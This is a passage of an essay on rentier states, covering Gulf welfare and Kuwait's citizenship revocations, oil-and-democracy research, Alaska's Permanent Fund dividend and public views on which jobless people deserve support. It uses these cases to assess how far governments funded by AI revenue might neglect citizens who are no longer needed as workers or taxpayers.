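
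### What citizens receive

In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, most employed citizens work for the government or state-owned companies, and foreigners hold more than nine in ten private-sector jobs. Saudi Arabia has many more citizens and has pressed private employers to hire them, but foreigners still hold roughly three-quarters of private-sector jobs there.

A Kuwaiti citizen pays nothing for school, university or treatment in a public hospital, and buys electricity, water and petrol at subsidised prices. A married couple can apply for a plot of land and an interest-free loan of 70,000 dinars (about $230,000) to build on it, though families often wait many years for the land. The government also tops up the wages of Kuwaitis who work for private firms. The Emirates do the same, paying up to 7,000 dirhams (about $1,900) a month. Qatar gives citizens free water and electricity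 at home. Saudi Arabia is less generous per person, but since 2017 it has paid low- and middle-income households a monthly cash benefit that reaches roughly half of all Saudis.

Public jobs are the most valuable of these benefits, and they make it harder to say that the state does not need its citizens, because some citizens teach, nurse or police the streets. But Gulf governments could hire foreigners for much of this work at lower pay, as they already do in hospitals and schools, and they employ many more citizens in offices than the work requires. They also want some citizens as soldiers. Qatar, the Emirates and Kuwait all introduced or revived conscription between 2014 and 2017, but they had already been supporting their citizens for decades.

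### Are the citizens of oil states poor?

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), by contrast, believe that oil states neglect their people. In *Position*, they name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states "live in abject poverty". They propose a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models based on how much text the models process, partly because they think a government living on AI revenue might neglect its people too.

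Most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are not poor. The World Bank classes both countries as high-income economies, and the United Nations places both in the top group of its Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and schooling. People in both countries can expect to live to nearly 80, against a world average of about 73, and a child starting school can expect more than twelve years of education. These averages include millions of migrant workers, who usually earn much less than citizens, so average income probably understates what citizens have. Some Saudis are poor, and the government publishes little about them.

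The statement is much closer to the truth for Venezuela. Venezuelan universities estimated from a survey that about three-quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021. Yet Venezuela's government already depended on oil in the 1970s, when the country was among the richest in Latin America and held competitive elections. Smith and Waldner note that oil arguably paid for decades of Venezuelan democracy. Dependence on oil was roughly constant while living standards rose and then collapsed, so it cannot explain the collapse by itself. Falling oil prices and output, economic mismanagement and American sanctions all contributed.

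A token tax, like oil, would give governments an income that did not depend on workers. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about citizens. The Gulf record is a better argument for the tax than the one Irwin and colleagues give, because it shows that a government can live on something other than wages and still support its citizens. If oil income had made governments abandon their people, a state that lived on token taxes would be tempted to do the same.

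### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the political half of the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He gave each a democracy score from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on the value of its oil exports five years earlier, measured as a percentage of national income:

democracy score = constant − 0.0346 × oil exports + other factors

The other factors were mineral exports, average income, the share of Muslims in the population, OECD membership, the country's score five years earlier, and the year. Kuwait's oil exports were worth about 46 percent of its national income in 1995, which lowers its predicted score by about 1.5 points.

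Oil also raises incomes, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the net effect depends on how rich a country already is. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not have this harmful effect.

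Low taxes explained only part of the result. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue that came from personal, corporate and sales taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. States on the Arabian Peninsula scored 3.7 points lower than his other factors would predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by about 60 percent but did not eliminate it.

The main weakness of this method is that oil states may differ from others in ways nobody has measured. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil had no statistically significant effect. Haber and Menaldo (2009) built their study, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, around this comparison, using much longer historical records. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they grew more dependent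 on resources.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those records, which by then ran from 1800 to 2006. They agreed that oil did no clear harm to democracy before the 1970s, but argued that this was because a handful of Western companies had kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments took over the companies' assets in the 1970s, mostly between 1973 and 1976, and only then gained the large independent income that the theory is about. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so more than twice as often.

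Andersen and Ross's reply is persuasive about the timing, and it held when they compared each country with itself over time. But the effect may not be general. Smith and Waldner point out that Latin America's oil producers became democratic in the same period. They argue that any political curse is largely confined to the Arabian monarchies. Even there, they argue, the small states may mislead researchers, who can study only those that survived as separate countries.

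For the Gulf, the dispute is mainly about how much oil has helped keep the ruling families in power, since they ruled before anyone found it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, says that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. None of these studies measured how well governments provided for their people. They are evidence that citizens may find it harder to win political rights when their ruler does not need their taxes. This is close to relative disempowerment, the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

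### Why the rulers are generous

Gulf monarchies can afford to be generous because their populations are small. The table uses rough figures for 2025, assumes a price of $70 a barrel, and shows the value of the oil before extraction costs.

| Country | Barrels a day | Citizens | Oil per citizen per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2.5 million | 1.55 million | $41,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9.5 million | 19 million | $13,000 |
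| Venezuela | 0.9 million | 28 million | $800 |
| Nigeria | 1.5 million | 230 million | $170 |

No Nigerian government could pay for Kuwaiti benefits out of oil, because Nigeria has too little oil per citizen. But a ruler with plenty of oil per citizen could also keep the money. In the mid-2000s Equatorial Guinea, a small dictatorship in central Africa, produced nearly as much oil per citizen as Saudi Arabia does now. Its president's family became very rich while most of the population stayed poor, which is close to what the intelligence curse predicts. Oil wealth therefore makes generosity possible but doesn't explain why the Gulf rulers chose it.

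Fear of revolt explains some of this support. In January 2011, days after Tunisia's president fled a popular uprising, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for 14 months. Officially, the gift marked national anniversaries. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending, or roughly $7,000 per citizen. The money was to pay for 500,000 homes, higher public wages and 60,000 new posts in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the Saudi king was evidently using both patronage and force.

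But Kuwait had been building free schools and hospitals since the 1950s, long before 2011. Members of ruling families needed supporters against rivals within the family, as well as protection from the public. According to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, a senior member of Kuwait's ruling family, wanted to become crown prince, which required parliament's approval. He registered large numbers of Bedouin, who belonged to the region's tribes, as full citizens so that they would elect legislators who backed him. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. He never became crown prince, but the families he had registered kept their citizenship and benefits.

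Family and tribal ties probably also make neglect harder. Kuwait had a few hundred thousand citizens in the 1960s, and many of them could reach a member of the ruling family through a relative or a tribal leader. The effect of these ties is hard to separate from that of leverage, because an offended tribal leader can withdraw his tribe's support.

Rulers have also wanted foreign governments and their own people to regard them as legitimate. Iraq's 1990 invasion drove Kuwait's ruling family into exile until an American-led army restored it. According to New Lines Magazine, leading members of the family concluded that a more open parliament would strengthen Kuwait's standing abroad in any future crisis. Parliament gave the children of naturalised citizens full political rights in 1994 and gave women the vote in 2005.

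Each of these motives gave citizens some leverage over their rulers that did not depend on work or taxes. Like the case of British pensioners, the Gulf is therefore strong evidence against the premise about labour and tax leverage, but not against the broader claim about people with no leverage at all. The support has lasted for more than two generations, through several changes of ruler and the low oil prices of the late 1980s and 1990s.

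### What an elected parliament was worth

The political scientist Michael Herb compared Kuwait with the Emirates in *The Wages of Oil* (2014). Both have small citizen populations, ruling families and large oil reserves, but Kuwait had an elected parliament that could block laws and question ministers, while the Emirates have only an advisory council. Herb argues that this difference shaped who benefited from the economy.

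Most Kuwaiti voters lived on government salaries, so their representatives pressed for more public jobs, higher pay and cheaper loans. The representatives had little interest in helping private businesses that mostly employed foreigners. In the Emirates, no parliament could object, and the rulers built an economy of property, trade and tourism that depended on millions of foreign workers, above all in Dubai. Ruling families and merchants received much of the profit, and citizens became a small minority in their own country. According to Herb, Kuwaitis won more from the state through parliament than Emiratis received from rulers who were free to decide what to give them.

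Taxes also give his argument some support. The Gulf monarchies agreed in 2016 to introduce a value-added tax, a tax on purchases. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates began charging it in 2018. Kuwait, where many members of parliament opposed it, had still not done so when the parliament closed in 2024. But Qatar, which has never had a parliament with comparable powers, had not introduced the tax either.

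Herb's comparison has limits. Citizens of Abu Dhabi, which owns most of the Emirates' oil, live at least as comfortably as Kuwaitis, but those in the poorer northern emirates do not. Critics also blame the Kuwaiti parliament for high spending and constant quarrels with ministers, which delayed projects that might have benefited citizens later. Still, his work suggests that people who pay almost no tax can use votes to increase their share of a state's income. The rentier slogan is too strong, because Kuwaitis had real, if incomplete, representation for decades while paying almost no tax.

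### Kuwait removes citizens

Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023. His government began to revoke citizenships in March 2024, while no parliament was sitting. On 10 May, a month after an election, he dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Revocations rose quickly from October.

Kuwait's interior minister put the number of citizenship revocations at about 50,000 in August 2025. The government stopped publishing regular totals the next month, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). By 15 April 2026 the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group, had counted 71,059 revocations in the official gazette, equal to 4.6 percent of all citizens. Spouses, children and grandchildren who obtained their nationality through those people can lose it too. A Kuwaiti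 academic told New Lines Magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000. The higher figure would be nearly one citizen in five.

The revocations have continued. The government named 2,192 people in June 2026, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), and 415 in early October. On 6 December it announced 33 more, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

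Ministers say they are correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality. Some people did obtain papers dishonestly. New Lines Magazine describes a shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received another man's citizenship file. But most of those affected had become citizens legally. The largest group is foreign women who married Kuwaiti men and gave up their original nationality, as Kuwait required. The Newsroom Initiative estimated that 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in under two months in the winter of 2024–25. Others were children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, or people whom the state had naturalised for exceptional service.

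Neither usefulness nor wealth protected people from losing Kuwaiti citizenship. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* names Muthana Al-Sartawi, a surgeon who had patented a technique for replacing knees, among about 681 people who lost citizenship granted on merit. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that the 415 people named in October included a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar. Descent now matters more, as the law reserves full citizenship for people whose families had settled in Kuwait by 1920.

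A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship may also lose a government job, a pension, free health care and access to a bank account. One widow, who has a child with special needs and depended on a state allowance, told New Lines Magazine that she might not be able to pay her rent. She can lose both her vote and her state support, whereas a Victorian labourer on poor relief lost his vote but kept his relief. The government has let some foreign wives keep their jobs and certain benefits, but the interior minister said it would restore privileges only to those whose "security file is clean".

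#### Legal remedies

The victims of Robodebt were eventually able to challenge their treatment in court, but Kuwaitis have almost no way to challenge decisions on their nationality. Decree-Law 52, which took effect on 13 April 2026, defines all such decisions as acts of sovereignty that judges may not review, and removes every benefit a person gained through citizenship, according to the accountancy firm KPMG (2026).

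The government set up a grievances committee in 2025. Benswait, a researcher in London who was born stateless in Kuwait, doubts in *A Crisis of Statelessness* that the committee can help the foreign wives, because the government has abolished the article of law under which they became citizens. He writes that only one woman, Salwa Al-Sayed, protested publicly. She said in an online discussion in March 2025 that she wanted her nationality back. Police arrested her within a day, and the government deported her to Egypt.

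According to Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, the government instead expects people to hand in their documents and sign a "voluntary" waiver of their Kuwaiti nationality within three or four months. They then receive temporary papers and have a year to recover an old nationality or find a new one. This is practically impossible for someone whose parents or grandparents were the ones who became Kuwaiti.

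#### Why citizens lost their protection

New Lines Magazine's sources disagree about the motive for Kuwait's campaign. The emir and his interior minister speak of returning the country to its "native" people, an idea that a small pressure group had promoted for years. A former member of parliament thinks the real target is Kuwaiti democracy. Most naturalised citizens come from Bedouin families, who had become the core of the parliamentary opposition. But a young Bedouin man denied that the campaign was aimed at his community, and the thousands of foreign wives were not an organised opposition.

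Such campaigns have a further appeal in a state funded by oil. A new citizen with a job adds to public revenue in a country that relies on taxes, but in Kuwait mainly adds another claim on the same oil. Nativist speakers accused Bedouin Kuwaitis of hiding Saudi nationality to seize the country's wealth. Those who are still citizens after such a campaign can expect to share the money with fewer people, though nobody has shown that this was the emir's reason.

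Parliament had given some protection against such measures. In 1995 it reversed a 1987 decree that an earlier emir had issued while parliament was suspended, and the government now partly relies on that decree to justify stripping the wives of citizenship. But the protection was unreliable. Governments revoked opponents' citizenship in the 2010s, and a proposal to give that power to judges failed after the 2016 election. The emir who closed parliament also began the mass revocations, so one cannot tell how far a sitting parliament would have stopped him.

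The government is also reducing the number of people who could vote if parliament returned. A decree of 23 August 2026 bars naturalised citizens from voting, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office* (2026). Before the decree, they gained the vote after 30 years. No election is scheduled, and parliament's suspension can last until May 2028.

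Public opposition to the revocations has been weak. In December 2009 about 5,000 people, including members of parliament, demonstrated against a television channel that had questioned the loyalty of the tribes, and the government closed the channel. By contrast, in December 2024 a women's association cancelled an event on the revocations under government pressure. Fear is one reason for the weak opposition, since most citizens still have their benefits and could lose them by speaking up for a neighbour. Some Kuwaitis also say that they lost faith in opposition politicians.

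### The people the Gulf does need

Migrant workers build the Gulf's towers, clean its houses and staff its shops, but the states' need for their work does not secure them good treatment. They are less protected than the citizens. Their permission to stay usually depends on having an employer, governments restrict or ban strikes, and a worker who causes trouble can face deportation. They do not share in the free housing or public jobs, and hardly any can become citizens.

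A defender of the leverage argument can explain this by noting that the economy needs migrants as a group but can replace any one of them from a large supply of poorer people abroad, so they have little labour leverage. The treatment of citizens is harder to explain this way, because they do much less of the necessary work and still receive far more. They receive more because they have a recognised claim on the state that migrants lack.

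Kuwait's Bidun, whose name comes from the Arabic for "without", are an even harder case. They are more than 90,000 people who have no nationality, although most were born in Kuwait. Many belong to tribes that lived in the area before anyone drew its borders. Before the Iraqi invasion, Bidun men made up much of the lower ranks of Kuwait's army and police. Kulveit and colleagues think military service is one of the main things states reward their people for, yet Kuwait never gave most of these men citizenship. After the war it dismissed many of them, partly because it suspected them of having helped Iraq.

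One Bidun man told New Lines Magazine that he considered himself better off than the people who had just lost their citizenship, because he had a job and had learned to cope. The newly stateless have to learn to cope in middle or old age, with mortgages and pensions that were set up for them as Kuwaiti citizens.

### Less money and fewer officials

Gulf governments can reduce support for full citizens too. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, Saudi Arabia stopped paying state employees a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month, and in July it raised VAT from 5 to 15 percent. Rentier theory implies that a government that starts taxing its people will face demands for representation. Saudis had no elected national parliament through which to object, and six years later they still have none, although the threat of prison may have kept many demands private. Ross found that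 the effect of taxes on democracy disappeared within two or three years, so people who respond to a tax increase seem to do so quickly.

Budgets were tight again before war reached the region in February 2026. Saudi Arabia had planned a deficit of 165 billion riyals (about $44 billion) for 2026. In 2025, Kuwait's government gave itself the power by decree to borrow up to 30 billion dinars, after parliament had refused for years to pass a similar law. Kuwait can run deficits for longer than most countries. Outside estimates put its national investment fund at about $1 trillion, or more than $600,000 for each citizen, but citizens have no individual shares that they could sell or claim in court.

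In January 2025, Abu Dhabi's government announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automate all its processes by 2027 and become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government. The state employs most working citizens there, so the plan would automate the kind of job through which they receive much of their share of the oil income.

Citizens whose government jobs are automated may keep their salaries. The government already pays many people whose work it could do without, and dismissing them would anger the families on whom the rulers rely. But automation would remove officials who might quietly ignore an order that harms their relatives. The rulers would still need millions of migrants to keep the cities running. If machines replaced the migrants as well, only family ties, the capacity for unrest and the rulers' wish for legitimacy would protect citizens'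 income. A ruler can also quickly decide that some of them are no longer citizens, as happened in Kuwait.

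## Alaska's oil dividend

Like the Gulf monarchies, Alaska gets most of its revenue from oil and from investments made with oil money, but its residents elect their government. They have paid no state income tax since 1980, and there is no state sales tax. Each year the state pays nearly all of them an equal sum, regardless of age or income. Alaska's experience over more than forty years can therefore help test whether voters lose influence over a government that does not tax their work.

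### How the fund and the dividend work

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights, and legislators soon spent it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to save part of the state's future oil income. At least 25 percent of the state's oil and mineral royalties must go into the Permanent Fund, which holds shares, property and other assets. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings, but spending its capital would require another constitutional amendment. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* puts the fund's value at $89.3 billion in April 2026, or about $120,000 for each resident.

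The idea of a dividend came from Governor Jay Hammond, a commercial fisherman who had seen most of the profit from Alaska's fish go to people from outside the state. When oil revenue soared after 1979, much of the new spending went to builders, government workers and people with subsidised loans, according to Goldsmith's *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2010). Hammond wanted a payment that would reach everyone. The plan that passed in 1980 would have paid each adult $50 a year for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers. The legislature then gave every resident, including children, an equal payment, which was $1,000 in the first year.

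The legislature also wrote a formula for later years, which the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* describes:

dividend = (½ × 21% × the fund's net income over five years − costs) ÷ eligible residents

Taking 21 percent of five years' income gives slightly more than one average year's income, so a single bad year on the stock market does not wipe out the dividend. In 2016 the formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends and related costs. The rest of the calculation follows from that figure:

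- The fund's net income over five years was about $12.97 billion.
- 21 percent of that is $2.724 billion, and half of this is $1.362 billion.
- Administration and related costs took about $43 million, which leaves $1.319 billion.
- Divided among the 638,178 people who were paid, this comes to about $2,066 each.

They actually received $1,022, because the governor had vetoed about half of the money.

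### What the dividend has been worth

The table shows, in 2025 dollars, the yearly amounts from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and the $1,000 paid in 2025. It leaves out a separate $1,200 payment in 2008.

| Years | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–89 | $1,870 | $1,030 (1984) | $3,340 (1982) |
| 1990–99 | $2,440 | $2,090 (1995) | $3,420 (1999) |
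| 2000–09 | $2,410 | $1,390 (2005) | $3,670 (2000) |
| 2010–15 | $1,900 | $1,230 (2012) | $2,810 (2015) |
| 2016–25 | $1,720 | $1,000 (2025) | $3,610 (2022) |

In 2026 residents received another $1,000, plus $200 because the war in Iran had raised the price of oil (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

The fund held $26 billion in 1999, or about $50 billion in 2025 dollars, and has grown a great deal since. The dividend has still shrunk because legislators now use most of the money for other purposes.

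### The vote of 1999

Alaska's politicians first tried to use the fund's earnings for public services in 1999, when falling oil production and prices had left a budget gap of about $1 billion. They asked voters to approve this in a special election on 14 September. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) promised dividends of at least $1,700 in each of the first two years and about $1,340 after that, with no income tax.

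The governor, most legislators, business groups and the big oil companies supported the plan. Conservatives opposed it because they wanted spending cuts, environmentalists because they wanted higher taxes on oil companies, and advocates for the poor because a smaller dividend would hurt poor people most. About 82 percent of voters rejected it in the preliminary count, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. The vote was only advisory, but legislators did not touch the dividend for another 17 years.

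Alaskans paid almost nothing towards their state government, yet they prevailed over nearly everyone who ran it. This counts against the view that people who pay no tax lose their say. But the opponents agreed only on what they did not want. The state Senate had already unanimously rejected an income tax that year, and the budget gap closed for a time mainly because oil prices recovered.

### The veto and the court ruling

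Goldsmith, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, wrote in 2010 that no legislator would propose a smaller dividend, for fear of losing every later election. He noted that this fear was the dividend's only protection, because the constitution protects only the fund's capital.

Oil prices halved after 2014, and the state lost most of its revenue. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the money for dividends from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it met in July and did not vote on an override.

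Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. They argued that because the formula was law, the money should be transferred automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance, because its framers wanted legislators to weigh every need each year. The judges found that the 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund but not for earnings coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The Alaska Department of Law pointed out that this also made the legislature's own cut to the 2017 dividend constitutional.

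Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising full dividends. Voters could replace the governor who had cut their dividend, but this did not restore the old amount. Dunleavy proposed about $3,900 for 2025, and the legislature approved $1,000, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

### Dividends or schools

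The fund's earnings now pay for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). A dividend of $1,000 costs $685 million, and only the education and health departments cost more. Legislators set all three amounts, so they can take extra money for schools out of the dividend.

Voters still have some influence over the result. In the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026, legislators approved a larger payment than the year before, but part of the money each time was energy relief, and high oil prices helped to pay for it in 2022 and 2026. In the election year 2020, the payment fell by more than a third. In 2026 the legislature divided part of its oil windfall fairly evenly between schools and residents. Schools are due to receive $115 million, according to Smith's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven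 oil revenue bonus* (2026), and the extra $200 for each resident cost about $120 million.

Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, objects to legislators cutting the dividend to pay for schools. In *The Friday column* (Keithley, 2026), he calculates that raising school spending by $342.6 million this way would cost a family of four $2,200, or about $550 a person. That is nearly 3 percent of income for someone who earns $20,000 and less than 0.3 percent for someone who earns $200,000. An income tax could take more from the rich and would also reach oil and fishery workers who live in other states.

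Keithley is right that poor families lose most from dividend cuts, though they also depend most on public schools. Legislators choose the cuts anyway, partly because they can make them in the yearly budget, whereas a new tax requires a new law. Well-off residents also save more by avoiding an income tax than they lose in dividends.

### Work and poverty

Many legislators feared in the early 1980s that people would stop working if the state sent them money. Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, so researchers cannot compare recipients with other Alaskans. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, therefore compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose weights that made the average resemble Alaska before 1982 in employment, age, education and industry, and then followed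 both until 2014.

The share of people with jobs differed by only 0.1 percentage points between Alaska and the substitute. The margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3, so the study rules out a collapse in work but not a modest decline. Part-time work rose by 1.8 points, or 17 percent, with the largest rise among married women. Some of the additional part-time workers may have cut their hours, while others may otherwise have had no job.

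Jones and Marinescu suspect that two effects cancelled each other out. Studies of lottery winners suggest that the extra income alone would have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend much of the money locally, and shops and restaurants hire people to serve them. The comparison cannot separate the dividend's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in Alaska in those years, such as the end of the income tax in 1980 and the oil slump later in the decade. The dividend is also far too small to live on. In 2009 it was $1,305, while the official poverty line for two people in Alaska was $18,210. The study therefore provides little evidence about what people would do with an income that covered their rent.

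Even this small sum reduces poverty a lot, because many families are just below the poverty line and receive a full payment for each child. In *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, Berman (2024) estimates that since 1990 the dividend has reduced the number of Alaskans in poverty by 20 to 40 percent. Without it, up to 15 percent of children would have been poor instead of 10 percent. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, where paid work is scarce, it lowered the poverty rate from 28 percent to less than 22 percent. The effect has weakened since 2000 as the dividend has lost value.

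These figures show what would happen if the dividend vanished and nothing replaced it. The state might have spent the money in other ways that helped the poor, but Goldsmith thinks it would most likely have gone to construction projects, which would have created fewer jobs and more inequality.

### A share instead of a benefit

To receive the dividend, Alaskans fill in a short form to show that they have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay. They don't have to look for work, prove hardship or attend an interview. Most American states tightened conditions on cash aid for poor families in the 1990s, but Alaska's legislature never attached a work requirement to the dividend.

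Goldsmith traces this to the idea of Alaska as an "owner state", whose people own the oil in common. Many residents see the dividend as their share of the profits, and nobody expects shareholders to work for their dividends. The Alaska dividend also goes to about nine in ten residents, so receiving it does not mark anyone as poor. A work requirement would threaten payments to retired people, children and rich people who live on investments, as well as to the unemployed.

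Some federal programmes treat the dividend as income, so a poor family may lose its benefits in the month the payment arrives. Since 1985 the state has used dividend money to make up the loss, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

Since 1989 legislators have also denied the dividend to people they consider undeserving, first those convicted of or imprisoned for serious crimes and later some with repeated lesser convictions. A company would not normally cancel a shareholder's dividend because he had gone to prison. The comparison with shareholders is weaker still because residents have nothing they can sell and, under the 2017 ruling, cannot sue for the sum in the formula. The public belief that residents are owners protects them from stigma and work tests, but it does not give them owners' legal rights.

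### What Alaskans still have

Alaska is a better test of how much power citizens keep when the state does not need their taxes than when it does not need their labour. A nurse who moves to Anchorage with two children pays no state income tax, while the state helps pay for the children's schooling and soon owes the family three dividends. A government that valued residents only for their taxes would see her as a burden. But hospitals, airlines and fisheries need workers, and their owners have influence over the legislature. Most adults have jobs, and the dividend added only about 3 percent to average income in 2009.

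Goldsmith worries that people who have never paid for state services will come to resemble "trust fund babies", and that government gets worse when residents do not have to decide together what to pay for. This is close to what rentier theory predicts, but he does not measure either effect. The 1999 vote suggests that a yearly payment can also make people watch their government closely, at least when the payment is at stake.

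Alaskans are also American citizens, and the federal government taxes both their wages and the dividend. It also funds food aid and pensions, which they would keep if the dividend stopped. They can move freely to another state, although Alaska would lose little revenue if they left. Kuwait favours long-settled families, but federal law bars Alaska from favouring them over newcomers.

Walker's veto cost each resident about $1,000, or roughly 2 percent of an average income, and people with wages could absorb the loss. If Alaskans lived entirely on the dividend, the same kind of veto could halve their income, and restoring it would take the votes of three-quarters of the legislature.

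## Who is thought to deserve support when many people do not work

Alaska does not require residents to look for work to receive its Permanent Fund dividend, but most of them have jobs. Elsewhere, many voters suspect people on benefits of avoiding work. If machines took most of the jobs, that suspicion might fade, or voters might find new ways to decide which jobless people deserve support, such as by past work, citizenship or usefulness.

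### Five criteria

In 1995 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot asked people in the Netherlands how far 29 different groups should have a right to financial support. He and his colleagues later identified five criteria behind such judgments, which Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education*, summarise. People seem more deserving

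- the less control they had over what happened to them;
- the more grateful and compliant their attitude;
- the more they have contributed to society or are likely to contribute (reciprocity);
- the more they share an identity with the person judging them;
- the greater their need.

Europeans apply these criteria with fairly consistent results. Van Oorschot found in 2006 that they ranked old people as the most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, then unemployed people and finally immigrants. British pensioners' standing fits this order.

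Michael Bang Petersen, a Danish political scientist, argues that most people make a quick, largely automatic judgment of whether the person is trying, rather than reasoning through such a list. Petersen thinks this habit evolved in small groups, where someone who shared food could expect help in return from an unlucky hunter but not from an idler. Fink et al. (2023), in *The Deserving and the Undeserving*, describe the related view that voters with little information use deservingness as a mental shortcut.

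In an experiment published in 2014, Petersen and Lene Aarøe tested how strong the shortcut is. When they gave no details about a man on benefits, Danes were more willing than Americans to support him. When they described him as a hard worker who had been unlucky, or as healthy but unwilling to work, the national difference almost disappeared. If a sentence or two can outweigh a lifetime in a different welfare system, opinion about the jobless might soften quickly once the cause of their unemployment was obvious. But people using the shortcut look for signs that a person is trying, and someone with no vacancies to apply for has few ways to show effort.

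### A worker replaced by AI

If graduates are the first to lose their jobs to AI, people may think they deserve less support because they seem to need it less. Diessner and colleagues showed Americans pairs of invented workers who had recently lost jobs paying $60,000 a year, and asked which should receive more income assistance. A college degree reduced a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. The effect was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs easily. Half of the 3,916 respondents had first read that computers and email had mostly benefited graduates, and this increased the effect by 2.6 points.

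The researchers ran the experiment in October 2024 and deliberately left AI out of the text. If AI hits well-paid professionals hardest, as the RAND brief on taxes predicts, voters might deny them sympathy because of an advantage they had already lost to AI. Diessner and colleagues suggest that attitudes to graduates could soften over time if AI took over their tasks, but expect beliefs about who gains from technology to change slowly.

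Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022), in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, found that Americans considered workers replaced by a machine less at fault than workers replaced by other Americans, and that fault affected support for benefits. But a Spanish experiment suggests that people are no more generous to workers displaced by technology than to those who lose their jobs for other reasons beyond their control. *Automation versus openness* asked people which of two unemployed workers should have priority for a guaranteed income with no time limit. A worker who had lost a job to robots or software was about 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one whose productivity had been low. Respondents were just as generous to people whose employer had moved production abroad or gone bankrupt through bad management.

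People can also sympathize with displaced workers without demanding new policies. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), Americans who read a story about automation did not become more supportive of government intervention. They did not think automation was particularly unfair, and they thought firms were justified in automating. By March 2026, however, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action (Boffa, Levi and colleagues, 2026). People may want help for displaced workers without blaming the employers who replaced them.

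None of these experiments asked about people who had never had a job. A 50-year-old accountant displaced by AI has paid taxes for decades, whereas her son, who found no vacancies when he left university, has no such record. He is as blameless as she is under the criterion of control, but he does worse on reciprocity.

Claimants are also judged on their attitude, and those who protest can lose sympathy. Protesters in Buenos Aires won places on work programmes by blocking roads, but the roadblocks also turned much of the middle class against them. A shared identity would help displaced workers if most voters had also lost their jobs, but it would not help immigrants, who are already considered the least deserving.

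### Marienthal, 1931 to 1932

The best-known study of a community without work describes Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929 and 1930. The factory had employed most of the village, and when researchers arrived in the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the results in 1933.

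The researchers kept a file on every family and collected long life histories from some of the villagers. They read schoolchildren's essays, counted library loans, and asked people to record their meals and what they did each hour. Each researcher also had to do something useful in the village, such as handing out clothes or running a sewing course, so that people would not feel spied on. The researchers watched from a window on the main street and timed how fast people walked. Men stopped far more often than women, who still had homes to run.

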